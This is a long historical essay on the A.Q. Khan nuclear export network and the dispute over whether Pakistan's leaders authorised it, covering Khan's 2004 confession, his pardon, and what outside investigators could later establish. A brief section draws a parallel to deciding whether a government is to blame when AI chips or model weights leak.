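# Rogue scientist or state policy: A.Q. Khan's nuclear exports and the problem of attributing AI leaks to governments

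## What was the A.Q. Khan network, and who oversaw it?

The A.Q. Khan network was a group of scientists, middlemen and companies that sold uranium enrichment technology abroad from the late 1980s to 2003. Its known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021), a metallurgist whom many Pakistanis regard as the father of their country's bomb, was at its centre. Until 2001 he ran Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), the state laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

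In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted alone, but he later retracted the confession. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, Pakistan's government denies authorising the exports, Khan has said either that he had authorisation or that his network acted without his active involvement, and neither side has offered proof.

Who should bear the consequences of A.Q. Khan's nuclear exports depends on the role Pakistan's leaders played in them. If they authorised the sales, Pakistan was secretly helping other states develop nuclear weapons, and the natural response is pressure on Pakistan. If Khan was an insider selling what he had no right to sell, the response is police work and better security. Acquiescence is an intermediate case, in which leaders know of a transfer and could stop it but let it go on. Any judgement has to start with what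 Khan was selling and who could have stopped him.

### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the fissile kind, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. The two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by their slight difference in weight. They convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feed it into a gas centrifuge, where a thin cylinder called the rotor spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle richer in uranium-235, and pipes carry this gas to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

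Pakistan built two main types of centrifuge. The older P-1 has an aluminium rotor, while the newer P-2 has one of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that lets it spin faster. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein (2005) estimate that 500 P-1s produce about a quarter of the material for one bomb each year, and that 10,000 P-2s produce enough for roughly ten. At those rates, making one bomb a year takes some 2,000 P-1s or 1,000 P-2s.

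Producing fissile material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, so governments guard the know-how. Each P-2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, some of which must survive speeds that would tear ordinary metal apart. A country with a proven design and a list of firms willing to sell the parts can skip much of the research.

### From Almelo to Kahuta

Khan acquired his centrifuge designs and his list of suppliers in the Netherlands. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that in May 1972 Khan, who had just finished a doctorate in Belgium, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Within a week he was visiting its plant at Almelo, with his employers' consent but without clearance. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and by September Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister,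 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner in Urenco gave him the designs of two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and he had them to himself for 16 days. In December 1975 he left suddenly for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan almost from the start. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had never been properly summoned.

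In Pakistan, Khan first joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), the older state nuclear body, under Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation). They quarrelled, and in July 1976 Bhutto gave A.Q. Khan his own laboratory. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, writes in *Pakistan: Political Transitions and Nuclear Management* (2012) that Bhutto also promised A.Q. Khan open-ended funding and direct access to the prime minister, access that only the PAEC's chairman had until then. The laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978. In 1981 General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, renamed it after A.Q. Khan.

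The PAEC remained a competitor, and *The Battle of the Khans* (Krepon, 2012) describes how Zia played the two bodies off against each other. They were still rivals in May 1998, when Pakistan prepared its first nuclear tests. The Chief of Army Staff, Pakistan's most powerful officer, gave the PAEC the lead, and Khan is said to have written to the prime minister deriding its team as "carpenters and blacksmiths". Such rivalry rewards results, and it gave Khan's superiors a reason to leave him alone while he produced them.

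Pakistani industry could not make centrifuges unaided, so Khan bought them abroad piece by piece. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) reports that buyers paid up to 50% above the market price, hid one critical item in a long order of items they did not need, and sent material home in diplomatic bags. Once export controls covered finished goods, they bought unfinished ones.

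Around the mid-1980s the network began to export as well as import. Laufer writes that Khan reportedly started to order twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and that KRL had unwanted P-1s as it moved to the P-2 centrifuge. Khan and his colleagues also published technical papers containing details that Western governments kept classified. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that these papers served as advertisements. Iran became the first major customer in 1987.

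Many of the people who helped Khan sell nuclear technology had earlier helped Pakistan buy it. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, names several in his chapter on the exports in Sokolski (2008), *Pakistan's Nuclear Future*, including the British engineer Peter Griffin, the German Gotthard Lerch and the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner. He argues that imports continued alongside the exports, so the flow did not simply reverse, as is commonly thought. Pakistan still needed foreign parts, and investigating the network would have meant investigating the people who could get them.

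### How the network was organised

Tertrais counts about 50 active participants in the network, with a dozen close associates around Khan, some of whom competed with one another. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, came closest to being its manager. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which rests largely on Tahir's own statements, he took over the family firm in 1985, won contracts to air-condition KRL's buildings, and through that work met Khan and the European middlemen. His company later served as a front for the network's orders.

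Roughly half a dozen specialised workshops supplied these men. Turkish firms assembled motors and power supplies. A South African company, Tradefin, built the equipment that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it out. In Malaysia, Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, made aluminium parts with a permanent staff of about 30, who believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Friedrich's son, Urs Tinner, was the factory's technical consultant. He took back each drawing once a part was finished and erased the files, and he reportedly took the computer's hard disk when he left in October 2003.

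Most of the goods went to Dubai under false papers, and Dubai companies sent them on. Fitzpatrick, who edited the most detailed study of the trade for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), told the United States Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) that Khan's partners chose countries with weak export controls, and that the network broke no law in some of them.

The Malaysian police called it "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy". That description is weak evidence by itself, because Tahir had reason to play down his own rank and Malaysia wanted to clear SCOPE. But Fitzpatrick, using a wider range of material, also describes loosely connected suppliers and intermediaries, some of whom started deals without Khan. He says the enterprise moved over the years from state control to largely private crime. Parts made in Malaysia could be shipped through Dubai without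 permission from Islamabad, but machines from KRL's own stores had to leave a guarded site in Pakistan.

### Who could give Khan orders

*Pakistan's nuclear oversight reforms*, a chapter of the IISS study published in 2007, states that KRL's security officials answered to the head of their own organisation and that Khan himself paid them. Their job was to keep out spies and saboteurs, and they had no channel for reporting imports, exports or foreign travel to anyone above Khan.

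The chain of command above him changed several times. Bhutto ran the nuclear programme personally and kept the generals out of its decisions. Zia, who was both president and army chief, controlled the programme until he died in a plane crash in August 1988. For the next eleven years the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power, an arrangement Pakistanis called the troika. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan (again no relation), who had helped to supervise the programme since the 1970s, had the last word on nuclear matters until 1993, and the army chief coordinated the work on his behalf. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, who became prime minister in December 1988, maintained that the other two never kept her fully informed. General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief at the time, disputes this.

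In July 1993 the army chief forced President Ishaq Khan and the prime minister to resign. Ishaq Khan distrusted the caretaker government, so he handed the secret files to army headquarters, which coordinated the programme from then on. The table matches leaders to years and leaves out caretaker governments. Its dates come from Sokolski's volume, and its last column draws on Feroz Khan's account.

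| Period | President | Prime minister | Army chief | Main nuclear authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To August 1988 | Zia ul-Haq | Muhammad Khan Junejo (to May 1988) | Zia ul-Haq | Zia |
| 1988–1990 | Ghulam Ishaq Khan | Benazir Bhutto | Mirza Aslam Beg | President, with army chief |
| 1990–1993 | Ghulam Ishaq Khan | Nawaz Sharif | Beg; Asif Nawaz from August 1991; Abdul Waheed Kakar from January 1993 | President, with army chief |
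| 1993–1996 | Farooq Leghari | Benazir Bhutto | Kakar; Jehangir Karamat from 1996 | Army headquarters coordinates |
| 1997–1999 | Leghari; Rafiq Tarar from 1998 | Nawaz Sharif | Karamat; Pervez Musharraf from October 1998 | Prime minister decides, army headquarters coordinates |
| October 1999–2003 | Tarar; Musharraf from June 2001 | None until late 2002, then Zafarullah Khan Jamali | Musharraf | Musharraf |

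Feroz Khan, who served in the army's nuclear staff, argues that the division of power in these years allowed A.Q. Khan to conduct his trade independently. In his account, the army had no legal authority over the laboratories, their directors could go straight to any of the three leaders, and A.Q. Khan played one leader off against another. This reading suits the army. The IISS chapter instead stresses how few people were involved. Nuclear decisions stayed with a handful of individuals throughout, and as late as 1990 the inner circle numbered six or seven. A circle that small could hardly lose track of who was responsible for KRL. The two accounts are compatible, because A.Q. Khan may have needed only one powerful patron, and with three centres of power a patron could approve something without the others hearing of it.

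Central oversight began only after the 1998 tests, when Sharif's government asked the army to design a command system. In December 1998 Musharraf, the new army chief, set up a staff that became the Strategic Plans Division. Its investigators quickly saw that confronting Khan, a national hero, could hurt their careers, so they wrote rules requiring scientists to get clearance for foreign travel and dealings with the press, and laboratories to report their spending. Khan clashed with the division over travel, media appearances and unauthorised sales of conventional arms. In February 2000 the government announced a National Command Authority, a committee of civilian and military leaders with the division as its secretariat, and KRL came under formal military control for the first time.

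In March 2001 Musharraf removed Khan from KRL. The public story was that this was a kind of promotion. Physics Today's *Pakistan Reshuffles Weapons Program* (2001) reported that Khan and the PAEC's chairman had both become advisers with the rank of cabinet minister. Musharraf later admitted that suspicion of nuclear dealings had been a critical factor in Khan's removal. Khan kept travelling, and the network's deliveries to Libya continued until late 2003, well after the new controls were in force.

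### The exposure of 2003

American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. In February 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear programmes, first saw Iran's centrifuges and recognised a modified Dutch design with distinctive changes, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006). That October the United States and Britain, working with German and Italian authorities, diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way from Dubai to Libya. Officials seized five containers at the Italian port of Taranto, which proved that the trade was still running.

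The cargo included thousands of aluminium parts, among them 2,208 casings, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. Malaysian nuclear specialists who studied photographs of the parts told the police that they could not positively identify them as centrifuge components, because other industries use similar ones.

In December 2003, Libya renounced its weapons programme and declared its foreign purchases to the IAEA. It also surrendered drawings for a nuclear warhead of Chinese design, reportedly in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. Pakistan arrested Khan on 31 January 2004 (MacCalman 2016, *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*), and he confessed on television four days later.

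### The same question in AI

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty. It might restrict who can buy AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. It might also require developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A competitor without the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and an ordinary customer's access may be enough for that. Chips pass through front companies much as centrifuge parts did. Weights are more like the blueprints that Khan took from the Netherlands, except that they fit on a small drive and the owner may never notice the copying. When chips or weights turn up where the agreement forbids them, the other parties will want to know whether a government sent them, let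 them leave or was the victim of theft. The government has good reason to claim theft in all three cases.

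## What did Khan confess, and why was he pardoned?

On 24 September 2003 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, met President Musharraf alone in his New York hotel suite and brought a briefcase of nuclear drawings that American spies had stolen from Khan. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported from Tenet's memoir that he accused Khan of betraying Pakistan and selling its secrets to the highest bidders. Musharraf recognised the P-1 centrifuge in the drawings, which included part numbers, dates and signatures. Dawn also reported that Musharraf says in his own memoir that he was at a loss for words and asked to keep the papers so he could start an investigation.

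Musharraf maintained that Washington gave him no evidence until October, according to Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. American officials insisted that they had raised the matter earlier. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had voiced his concerns to Musharraf by telephone that March, according to The Washington Times (2004).

Pakistan opened its inquiry in November 2003, after Iran had begun to tell the IAEA about its foreign suppliers. Musharraf writes that Pakistani intelligence then intercepted two letters from Khan. In one, Khan urged friends in Iran to keep his name from the IAEA and to name dead people instead, as he was doing in Pakistan. In the other, he told his daughter in London how to publicise Pakistan's nuclear secrets through British journalists. The evidence for the letters comes from Musharraf and his officials, who had a strong motive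 to discredit Khan. But if the letters are genuine, Khan was already lying to Pakistani investigators, which casts doubt on everything he told them later, including the parts that suited Musharraf.

Investigators also detained KRL staff. On 5 February Musharraf said 11 people were still in custody: seven scientists and engineers, three officers and a technician. The inquiry also questioned two retired army chiefs, Generals Beg and Karamat, and Musharraf said they were cleared, according to China Daily's *Pakistan's President pardons disgraced scientist* (2004). Newsline (2004), a Pakistani magazine, reports that the generals admitted negligence and an intelligence failure.

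More than four months passed between Tenet's visit and any public action against Khan. During that time, Libya gave up its weapons programme. The journalist Gordon Corera, in a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), calls this the most important event in Khan's downfall. People close to the Pakistani government said much the same to The Christian Science Monitor for its article *Pakistan and its proliferator*. Once Libya and Iran opened up, the origin of the equipment would come out, and Islamabad needed an explanation ready.

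### The first week of February 2004

On 31 January the National Command Authority dismissed Khan as adviser to the prime minister, and the government confined him to his home. The next day a senior military official told journalists that Khan had confessed in detail to supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea.

That confession was a signed 12-page statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, Khan appears to have written it under pressure, and Pakistan had still not published it as of May 2005. Its contents are known only from leaks. Newsline reported that the deals took place in Dubai, Istanbul and Casablanca between 1988 and 2001, and that, by some accounts, Khan said Pakistani air force planes had carried goods to Dubai.

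Other leaks implicated senior officers. A Pakistani official close to the investigation told The Christian Science Monitor that Khan had said Beg and Karamat authorised the sales. Beg called this a "pack of lies". On Tuesday 3 February, a friend of Khan's told reporters that senior officers, including Musharraf, had known everything.

Khan's public position changed the following day. *Qadeer Seeks Pardon* (Haider and Farooq, 2004) reports that he met Musharraf at the president's office in Rawalpindi and submitted a petition for mercy. Afterwards he said the president had been "extremely kind and understanding". The National Command Authority referred the petition to the cabinet, and state television interrupted its programmes to show Khan reading a statement.

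### What Khan said on television

Khan's statement is fewer than 500 words long, and the admission takes up two sentences. He said the investigation had established that "many of the reported activities did occur", at his behest. He said officials had confronted him with their findings, and he had "voluntarily admitted that much of it is true and accurate".

He did not describe the activities or name any country, buyer, accomplice, date or sum of money, and he never mentioned centrifuges. The nearest he came to a date was "the last two decades", which referred to the allegations. The words "many" and "much" also left him room to deny particular allegations, since he did not say which ones he rejected.

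Listeners knew that Khan meant Iran, Libya and North Korea only because officials had briefed the press. The government was therefore able to change its story without contradicting the broadcast. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service found that Pakistan was still denying any nuclear transfer to North Korea, although its own officials had told reporters that Khan had confessed to one.

The sentence that mattered most to the government was Khan's assurance that nobody had authorised him, but its exact wording is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004) gives it as "never ever any kind of authorization for these activities by the government". The Guardian's transcript, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'[E]rrors of judgment related to unauthorised proliferation activities'* (2004), differs only in spelling. But Outlook India's *'In Good Faith'* (2004) and The Christian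 Science Monitor both end the sentence "by a government official". Outlook India's editors drew attention to the word "government", presumably because Pakistanis often speak of the government and the army as separate powers. Read literally, Khan's statement about officials could be true even if a general had approved the sales.

The transcripts differ in a second place. In the FAS and Guardian versions, the activities were "inevitably" initiated at Khan's behest, which is hard to make sense of. Outlook India and Clary's *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (2004) have "invariably", which would mean that Khan started every deal. A recording might settle both points, but the website Nonproarchive, which reproduces the Guardian text, has found no video of the broadcast.

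The denial is narrow in both variants. Khan denied having authorisation, but he did not claim that his superiors were unaware, so they could have known and let him proceed. Acting on his own initiative would not rule out permission either, because he could have proposed a deal and then had it approved.

Khan also said that he had acted "in good faith", as had his subordinates on his instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the official account. Musharraf told reporters the next day that Khan's motive was money and, according to Dawn, refused to explain what Khan had meant by good faith. Someone who believed he was serving his country, or had a patron's approval, would be more likely to claim good faith than someone who sold state secrets for cash. Newsline reports another motive from the signed statement, that Khan wanted to strengthen the defences of Islamic countries, which could explain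 the exports to Iran and Libya but not those to North Korea.

PBS NewsHour's *Pakistani President Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) noted that he delivered all this in English. He addressed his "dear brothers and sisters" and asked for their pardon, yet most Pakistanis do not speak English well enough to follow such a speech. Foreign governments and reporters could follow every word. Musharraf writes that he had told Khan to seek forgiveness from the people directly, which would explain why Khan addressed the public but not why he used English.

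### The pardon

Prime Minister Jamali's cabinet met on 5 February, a public holiday, and recommended that Musharraf forgive Khan. Musharraf announced the pardon the same day at a press conference in Rawalpindi. He said Khan had made a written appeal and received a written pardon from him, according to The Tribune (2004), an Indian newspaper.

The pardon's legal basis was doubtful. Aitzaz Ahsan, a barrister and leading member of the opposition Pakistan People's Party, argued in Dawn's *Controversy over 'pre-trial' pardon* (2004) that Article 45 of the constitution lets a president pardon people only after a court has sentenced them, and no court had tried Khan. He said Pakistani law allowed a pardon before trial only for an accused person who agreed to testify against the others. An unnamed official replied that Article 45 also allowed a pardon before prosecution and cited President Ford's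 pardon of Richard Nixon, but conceded that there was no precedent in Pakistan.

Ahsan's objection bears on the evidence as well as the law. Prosecutors normally offer a suspect leniency in return for testimony against his accomplices and superiors. Khan appears to have received it for clearing his superiors and then keeping quiet. PBS NewsHour cites a Washington Post report in which a cabinet minister and a person who helped broker the deal said that Khan agreed to go on television in return for assurances that he would not be prosecuted. Another official told a Pakistani newspaper that Khan could live in peace if he promised to reveal nothing more. Intelligence officers gave Haider and Farooq a more favourable account of the bargain, in which Khan had agreed to give investigators all the information they needed. These accounts are compatible, since he could have talked freely to Musharraf's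 investigators and to nobody else. Musharraf said that weekend that Khan "should not talk for some time" and that he could keep his money, according to The Washington Times (2004).

The pardon's conditions emerged over the following days. On 9 February the foreign ministry's spokesman said it was not a "blanket pardon". Dawn reported that it covered only the charges Khan had already accepted, and that he would remain under strict surveillance with his movements restricted. Powell called it a "conditional amnesty" and later explained that Musharraf could revoke it. Because he could lose the pardon, Khan had a lasting reason to keep to his story.

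Musharraf had several reasons to avoid a trial. Khan was a national hero. Islamist parties were condemning Musharraf's alliance with the United States, and the secular opposition accused him of using Khan as a scapegoat. Musharraf had also survived two assassination attempts weeks before. A trial would have let Khan call witnesses and contradict the official account in public.

Musharraf gave reporters a further reason. He warned that if the world concluded that the government or the army had taken part, the UN Security Council would impose sanctions, other states would press Pakistan to give up its weapons, and its vital interests would eventually be in physical danger. Supposing for the sake of argument that the army had been involved, he asked, would it serve the national interest "to shout about it from the roof-top"? He was explaining why he would deny the army's involvement whether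 or not it had happened, so his denial is weak evidence, though he did not concede that the army was involved.

### Weighing the admission and the denial

Courts are wary of confessions made in custody under a promise of leniency, mainly because people may admit to things they did not do. There is little reason to worry about this with Khan's own role, because foreign governments could already show what he admitted. Before he confessed, American agents had penetrated his network, Libya had disclosed its purchases, and inspectors had seen Iran's centrifuges.

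His denial that anyone had authorised him has no such support. A statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that Pakistan's leaders did and did not authorise the sales. Suppose too that Khan, given his position that week, would have denied authorisation with a probability of 95% if there had been none and 90% if there had been some. The broadcast would then raise the probability that there was no authorisation from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. On these assumptions, the denial is very weak evidence even if it was true.

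Critics of Musharraf often make the opposite mistake of treating the pardon as proof of his guilt. The New York Times, in an editorial quoted in Dawn's *Pardon invites US media criticism* (2004), called the affair a "piece of theater" and said that Musharraf was without question part of the trade. A staged confession suggests that the authorities cared a lot about its contents. But an innocent president would also have wanted to avoid trying the country's most popular man, exposing its nuclear suppliers in court and inviting sanctions.

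The leaks from before the broadcast deserve a little more weight. The official who reported that Khan had accused Beg and Karamat was contradicting his own government's position and had no obvious reason to invent the story. But Khan had a reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true, because the prospect of generals on trial was his best leverage. The leak is therefore fair evidence that Khan accused the two men in private, and much weaker evidence that they were guilty.

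### Why Washington accepted the story

The White House endorsed Musharraf's account on the day of the pardon. Its spokesman, Scott McClellan, said Pakistan had broken up the network and that Washington valued Musharraf's assurances that his government had not been involved. In a speech the same day, Tenet praised the spies who had penetrated the network.

Reporters pressed the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, harder. He said the pardon was not a matter for the United States "to sit in judgment on", according to the transcript in DefenceTalk's *US administration staunchly defends Pakistan on its nuke probe* (2004). One reporter asked whether it was acceptable to spread nuclear technology as long as the offender confessed and stopped. Boucher said it was not, but each government could choose its own penalties. Asked whether investigators should examine what Pakistani leaders,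 including Musharraf, had known, he replied that Washington would expect them to. He also accepted that Pakistan wanted to run the inquiry alone, which left any investigation of Musharraf to his own subordinates.

The usual explanation for this mild response is that Washington needed Pakistan's help in the war in Afghanistan. Powell called Khan perhaps the biggest proliferator ever, but American and Pakistani officials told The Christian Science Monitor that Washington was preparing an offensive against al-Qaeda and the Taliban along the Afghan border and needed Pakistan's help. A Congressional Research Service chronology (2004) includes a late January press report of plans for a "spring offensive" that would enter Pakistan with Musharraf's assistance.

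Since the 1970s Congress has barred American aid to countries that deliver enrichment technology to others, or receive it, unless the president waives the ban. Blaming Pakistan's government for the exports would therefore have threatened its aid in a way that blaming Khan alone would not. The Bush administration asked Congress for $698 million in aid to Pakistan for the 2006 budget year, part of a five-year package worth $3 billion. President Carter had already cut off aid once over Pakistan's enrichment programme, in April 1979, but changed course after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

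Defenders of the policy argued that securing Pakistan's cooperation was more useful than accusing its government. Husain Haqqani, a Pakistani commentator writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2004), thought that a full accounting of past transfers and an end to future leaks mattered more, for the time being, than forcing Pakistan to admit an official role. Clary conceded that the pardon would do little to deter other potential sellers, but argued that Washington needed Islamabad's help to dismantle the network and secure Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Powell said the policy was producing "a steady stream of information" (Dawn, *Powell denies deal over Khan issue*, 2004).

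This defence can be checked against a private conversation in the Oval Office 18 months later, on 16 September 2005. During a discussion of Iran's nuclear programme, Vladimir Putin remarked that cooperation with Pakistan still existed. President Bush replied that he kept reminding Musharraf that Washington wanted to know what Khan and his associates had said. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush added, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005). The memorandum became public only in December 2025, after a lawsuit by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington.

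So the bargain delivered less than its defenders had hoped. It put Khan out of business, and Powell may have been right that it produced useful information early on. But if Bush was still asking in 2005 what the prisoners had said, the full accounting that Haqqani put first had not arrived. Washington's acceptance of the official story is not independent support for it, since the administration had strong reasons to accept it whether or not it was true.

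### House arrest, retraction and release

Khan spent four years confined to his villa in Islamabad without visitors, a telephone or the internet. Pakistan refused every foreign request to question him.

Khan's isolation eased only when Musharraf's hold on power weakened. An opposition coalition took office after the February 2008 elections, and the authorities reconnected Khan's telephone. That May he told the Guardian that the confession "was not of my own free will. It was handed into my hand", as Gulf News' *Pakistan scientist Khan says nuclear confession was forced* reported. He would not say whether he had taken the blame for the generals. He complained that Musharraf had privately promised him complete freedom in return for the broadcast and had broken his word.

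After retracting the confession, Khan gave varying accounts. In June he told an American news organisation that he had only introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses, which supplied the know-how, according to The Financial Express' *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants* (2008). By about July he was accusing Musharraf, the army and Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence agency. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, compared the confession with his later accounts, in which Khan and successive top generals traded access to centrifuge technology for foreign money and technical advice.

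Khan's retraction deserves the same scrutiny as his confession. By 2008 he wanted his freedom and reputation back, and Musharraf was a safe man to attack, so Khan would probably have disowned the broadcast even if it had been accurate. His claim that others wrote the text is believable, given the bargain surrounding it, but a confession written by others could still be true. Musharraf later denied having given Khan a speech to read and said that Khan had wept, grabbed his knees and begged for forgiveness. Khan dismissed this too, according to The News, a Pakistani daily. The two men are the main witnesses to their meeting, and each had reason to lie about it.

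On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a "free citizen", subject to undisclosed security measures, after finding that the smuggling charges against him could not be proved. The State Department called the lifting of restrictions "regrettable" and said Khan remained a serious proliferation risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest*. Weeks earlier Washington had imposed financial sanctions on Khan, 12 associates and three companies.

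The ruling does little to clear Khan, because the government that held the evidence had pardoned him instead of prosecuting him. He died in October 2021, aged 85, without standing trial for the exports.

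## What could outsiders establish without questioning Khan?

Foreign investigators never questioned Khan in person. They worked from his customers' records, the equipment those customers had bought, his middlemen's testimony and whatever Pakistan chose to hand over. This evidence let them reconstruct much of the trade, but they learned very little about who in Pakistan had approved it.

### What Pakistan refused and what it offered

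On 2 May 2006 Pakistan's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Tasnim Aslam, said of the investigation, "As far as we are concerned this chapter is closed," according to Dawn. The authorities had just released Mohammad Farooq, a scientist who had worked under Khan and had allegedly coordinated the network's foreign suppliers. He was the last of about a dozen detainees to be freed. Edward Royce, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Committee on International Relations, noted at a hearing later that month that Pakistan had prosecuted none of them (*The A.Q. Khan Network*, 2006).

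Aslam also ruled out direct American access to any Pakistani scientist. Foreign governments could send questions to Islamabad, where Pakistani officials would look into them and pass on the answers. At the hearing, Congressman Gary Ackerman pointed out that Washington therefore could not even be sure the answers came from Khan.

Apart from the problem of tampering, an interrogator who submits written questions can't follow up an evasive answer on the spot, or produce a document and ask the witness to explain it. Written questions also show in advance how much the questioner already knows, so Khan, or the officials handling his replies, could admit what foreigners had already found out and leave out the rest.

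ISI also wrote a report on Khan's activities. After it became public, Jeffrey Lewis, founder of the blog Arms Control Wonk, discussed it in the blog's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011). He presumed that Pakistan had meant to give foreign governments the report instead of access to Khan, and he found it revealing mainly for what it left out. ISI was a poor choice of author because foreigners wanted to know, among other things, how much Pakistan's own security services had known.

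Pakistan had real reasons to refuse access to Khan. In June 2006 a senior official told the press that Pakistan had shared all it knew and had put questions to Khan for the Americans, and that anything more would violate national sovereignty (story reposted by the blog Watandost, 2006). Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects most countries, so the agency had no right to demand an interview. Khan also knew a great deal about Pakistan's own bomb programme, and few governments would let foreign intelligence officers question someone with that knowledge.

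A full account of the network would have exposed Pakistan's own purchases as well. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told the same hearing that Pakistan refused to tell investigators which items it had bought from the network (*Prepared Statement of Mr. David Albright*, 2006). Pakistan apparently kept buying after Khan's fall. *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* (Kerr, Arms Control Today) describes a March 2005 press report that the country was still acquiring nuclear equipment abroad.

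All these reasons would have applied whether or not any general had approved Khan's exports, so the refusal is only weak evidence of official guilt. But they justify limiting the questions more than banning them altogether. Pakistan could have let IAEA staff interview Khan only about Iran, with Pakistani officials present and no questions about its own arsenal. The Washington Times (2006) suggested another motive for the ban, that Khan might disclose embarrassing details about senior officers and politicians.

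When American lawmakers again demanded access to Khan, the ministry replied that it had investigated thoroughly and would look into anything new, according to Dawn's *Foreigners access to Dr Khan ruled out*. In practice, foreigners had to find the new evidence first. The public could not judge how much Pakistan had already shared because neither the IAEA nor the United States had published the details, as Mishra (2006) observed in an Indian strategic studies journal.

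### The uranium particles in Iran

The most useful thing Pakistan provided was a set of centrifuge parts, which helped settle a dispute about Iran's enrichment. In 2003 IAEA inspectors had found particles of enriched uranium at Iranian sites, some of it highly enriched. Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% and that the particles had arrived on imported parts. If that was false, Iran might have had a secret plant or a hidden stock of material close to weapons grade.

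Inspectors test such claims by wiping surfaces with clean cloths. A laboratory then measures the isotopes in single particles too small to see. Each particle keeps the share of uranium-235 it had when it left enrichment, so the dust on a machine is a rough record of the uranium that has been around it.

The first results were confusing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), dated 1 September, listed three findings that Iran's explanation, contamination from imported parts, did not account for. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while the imported parts that had supposedly contaminated them carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. The traces at Natanz, Iran's pilot enrichment plant, differed from those at two workshops. Particles enriched to 36% turned up mainly at three of the places that held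 imported parts, but not at the others. The state that had supplied most of the contaminated parts, unnamed in the report, said that some of the imports might have come from elsewhere.

Even so, most of the highly enriched uranium at Natanz and the Kalaye Electric workshop matched the uranium on the imported parts reasonably well. The agency thought it plausible that Iran had not enriched it at either site. But the imported parts had been in Iran for years, so the match could not show where the uranium had come from. The inspectors needed parts that the supplier had never sent to Iran.

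According to Kerr, Pakistan had already let the IAEA take samples at several locations. On 1 April 2005 its foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, said Pakistan had agreed "in principle" to send centrifuges, but would not let the agency interview Khan or inspect nuclear facilities. Centrifuge parts reached the IAEA on 21 May. The agency's reports again did not name the sender, but its spokesman confirmed that Pakistan had provided components and uranium samples, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005).

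The IAEA's laboratory finished its analysis in early August, and a small team of Pakistani experts travelled to Vienna to review the data, according to Dawn's *Islamabad, IAEA review findings on uranium*. On 20 August a Western diplomat told the Associated Press that the highly enriched uranium had come in on imported equipment, according to Arab News' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (2005). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), dated 2 September, was more cautious, concluding that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin.

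Kerr quotes the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, using the same phrase in November 2004, six months before the parts arrived, so the comparison strengthened a view the agency already held. The finding explained only "most" of the highly enriched uranium and did not cover the low-enriched uranium. In June 2006, when inspectors found new traces on equipment from an Iranian military site, Washington again pressed Pakistan to let the UN question Khan.

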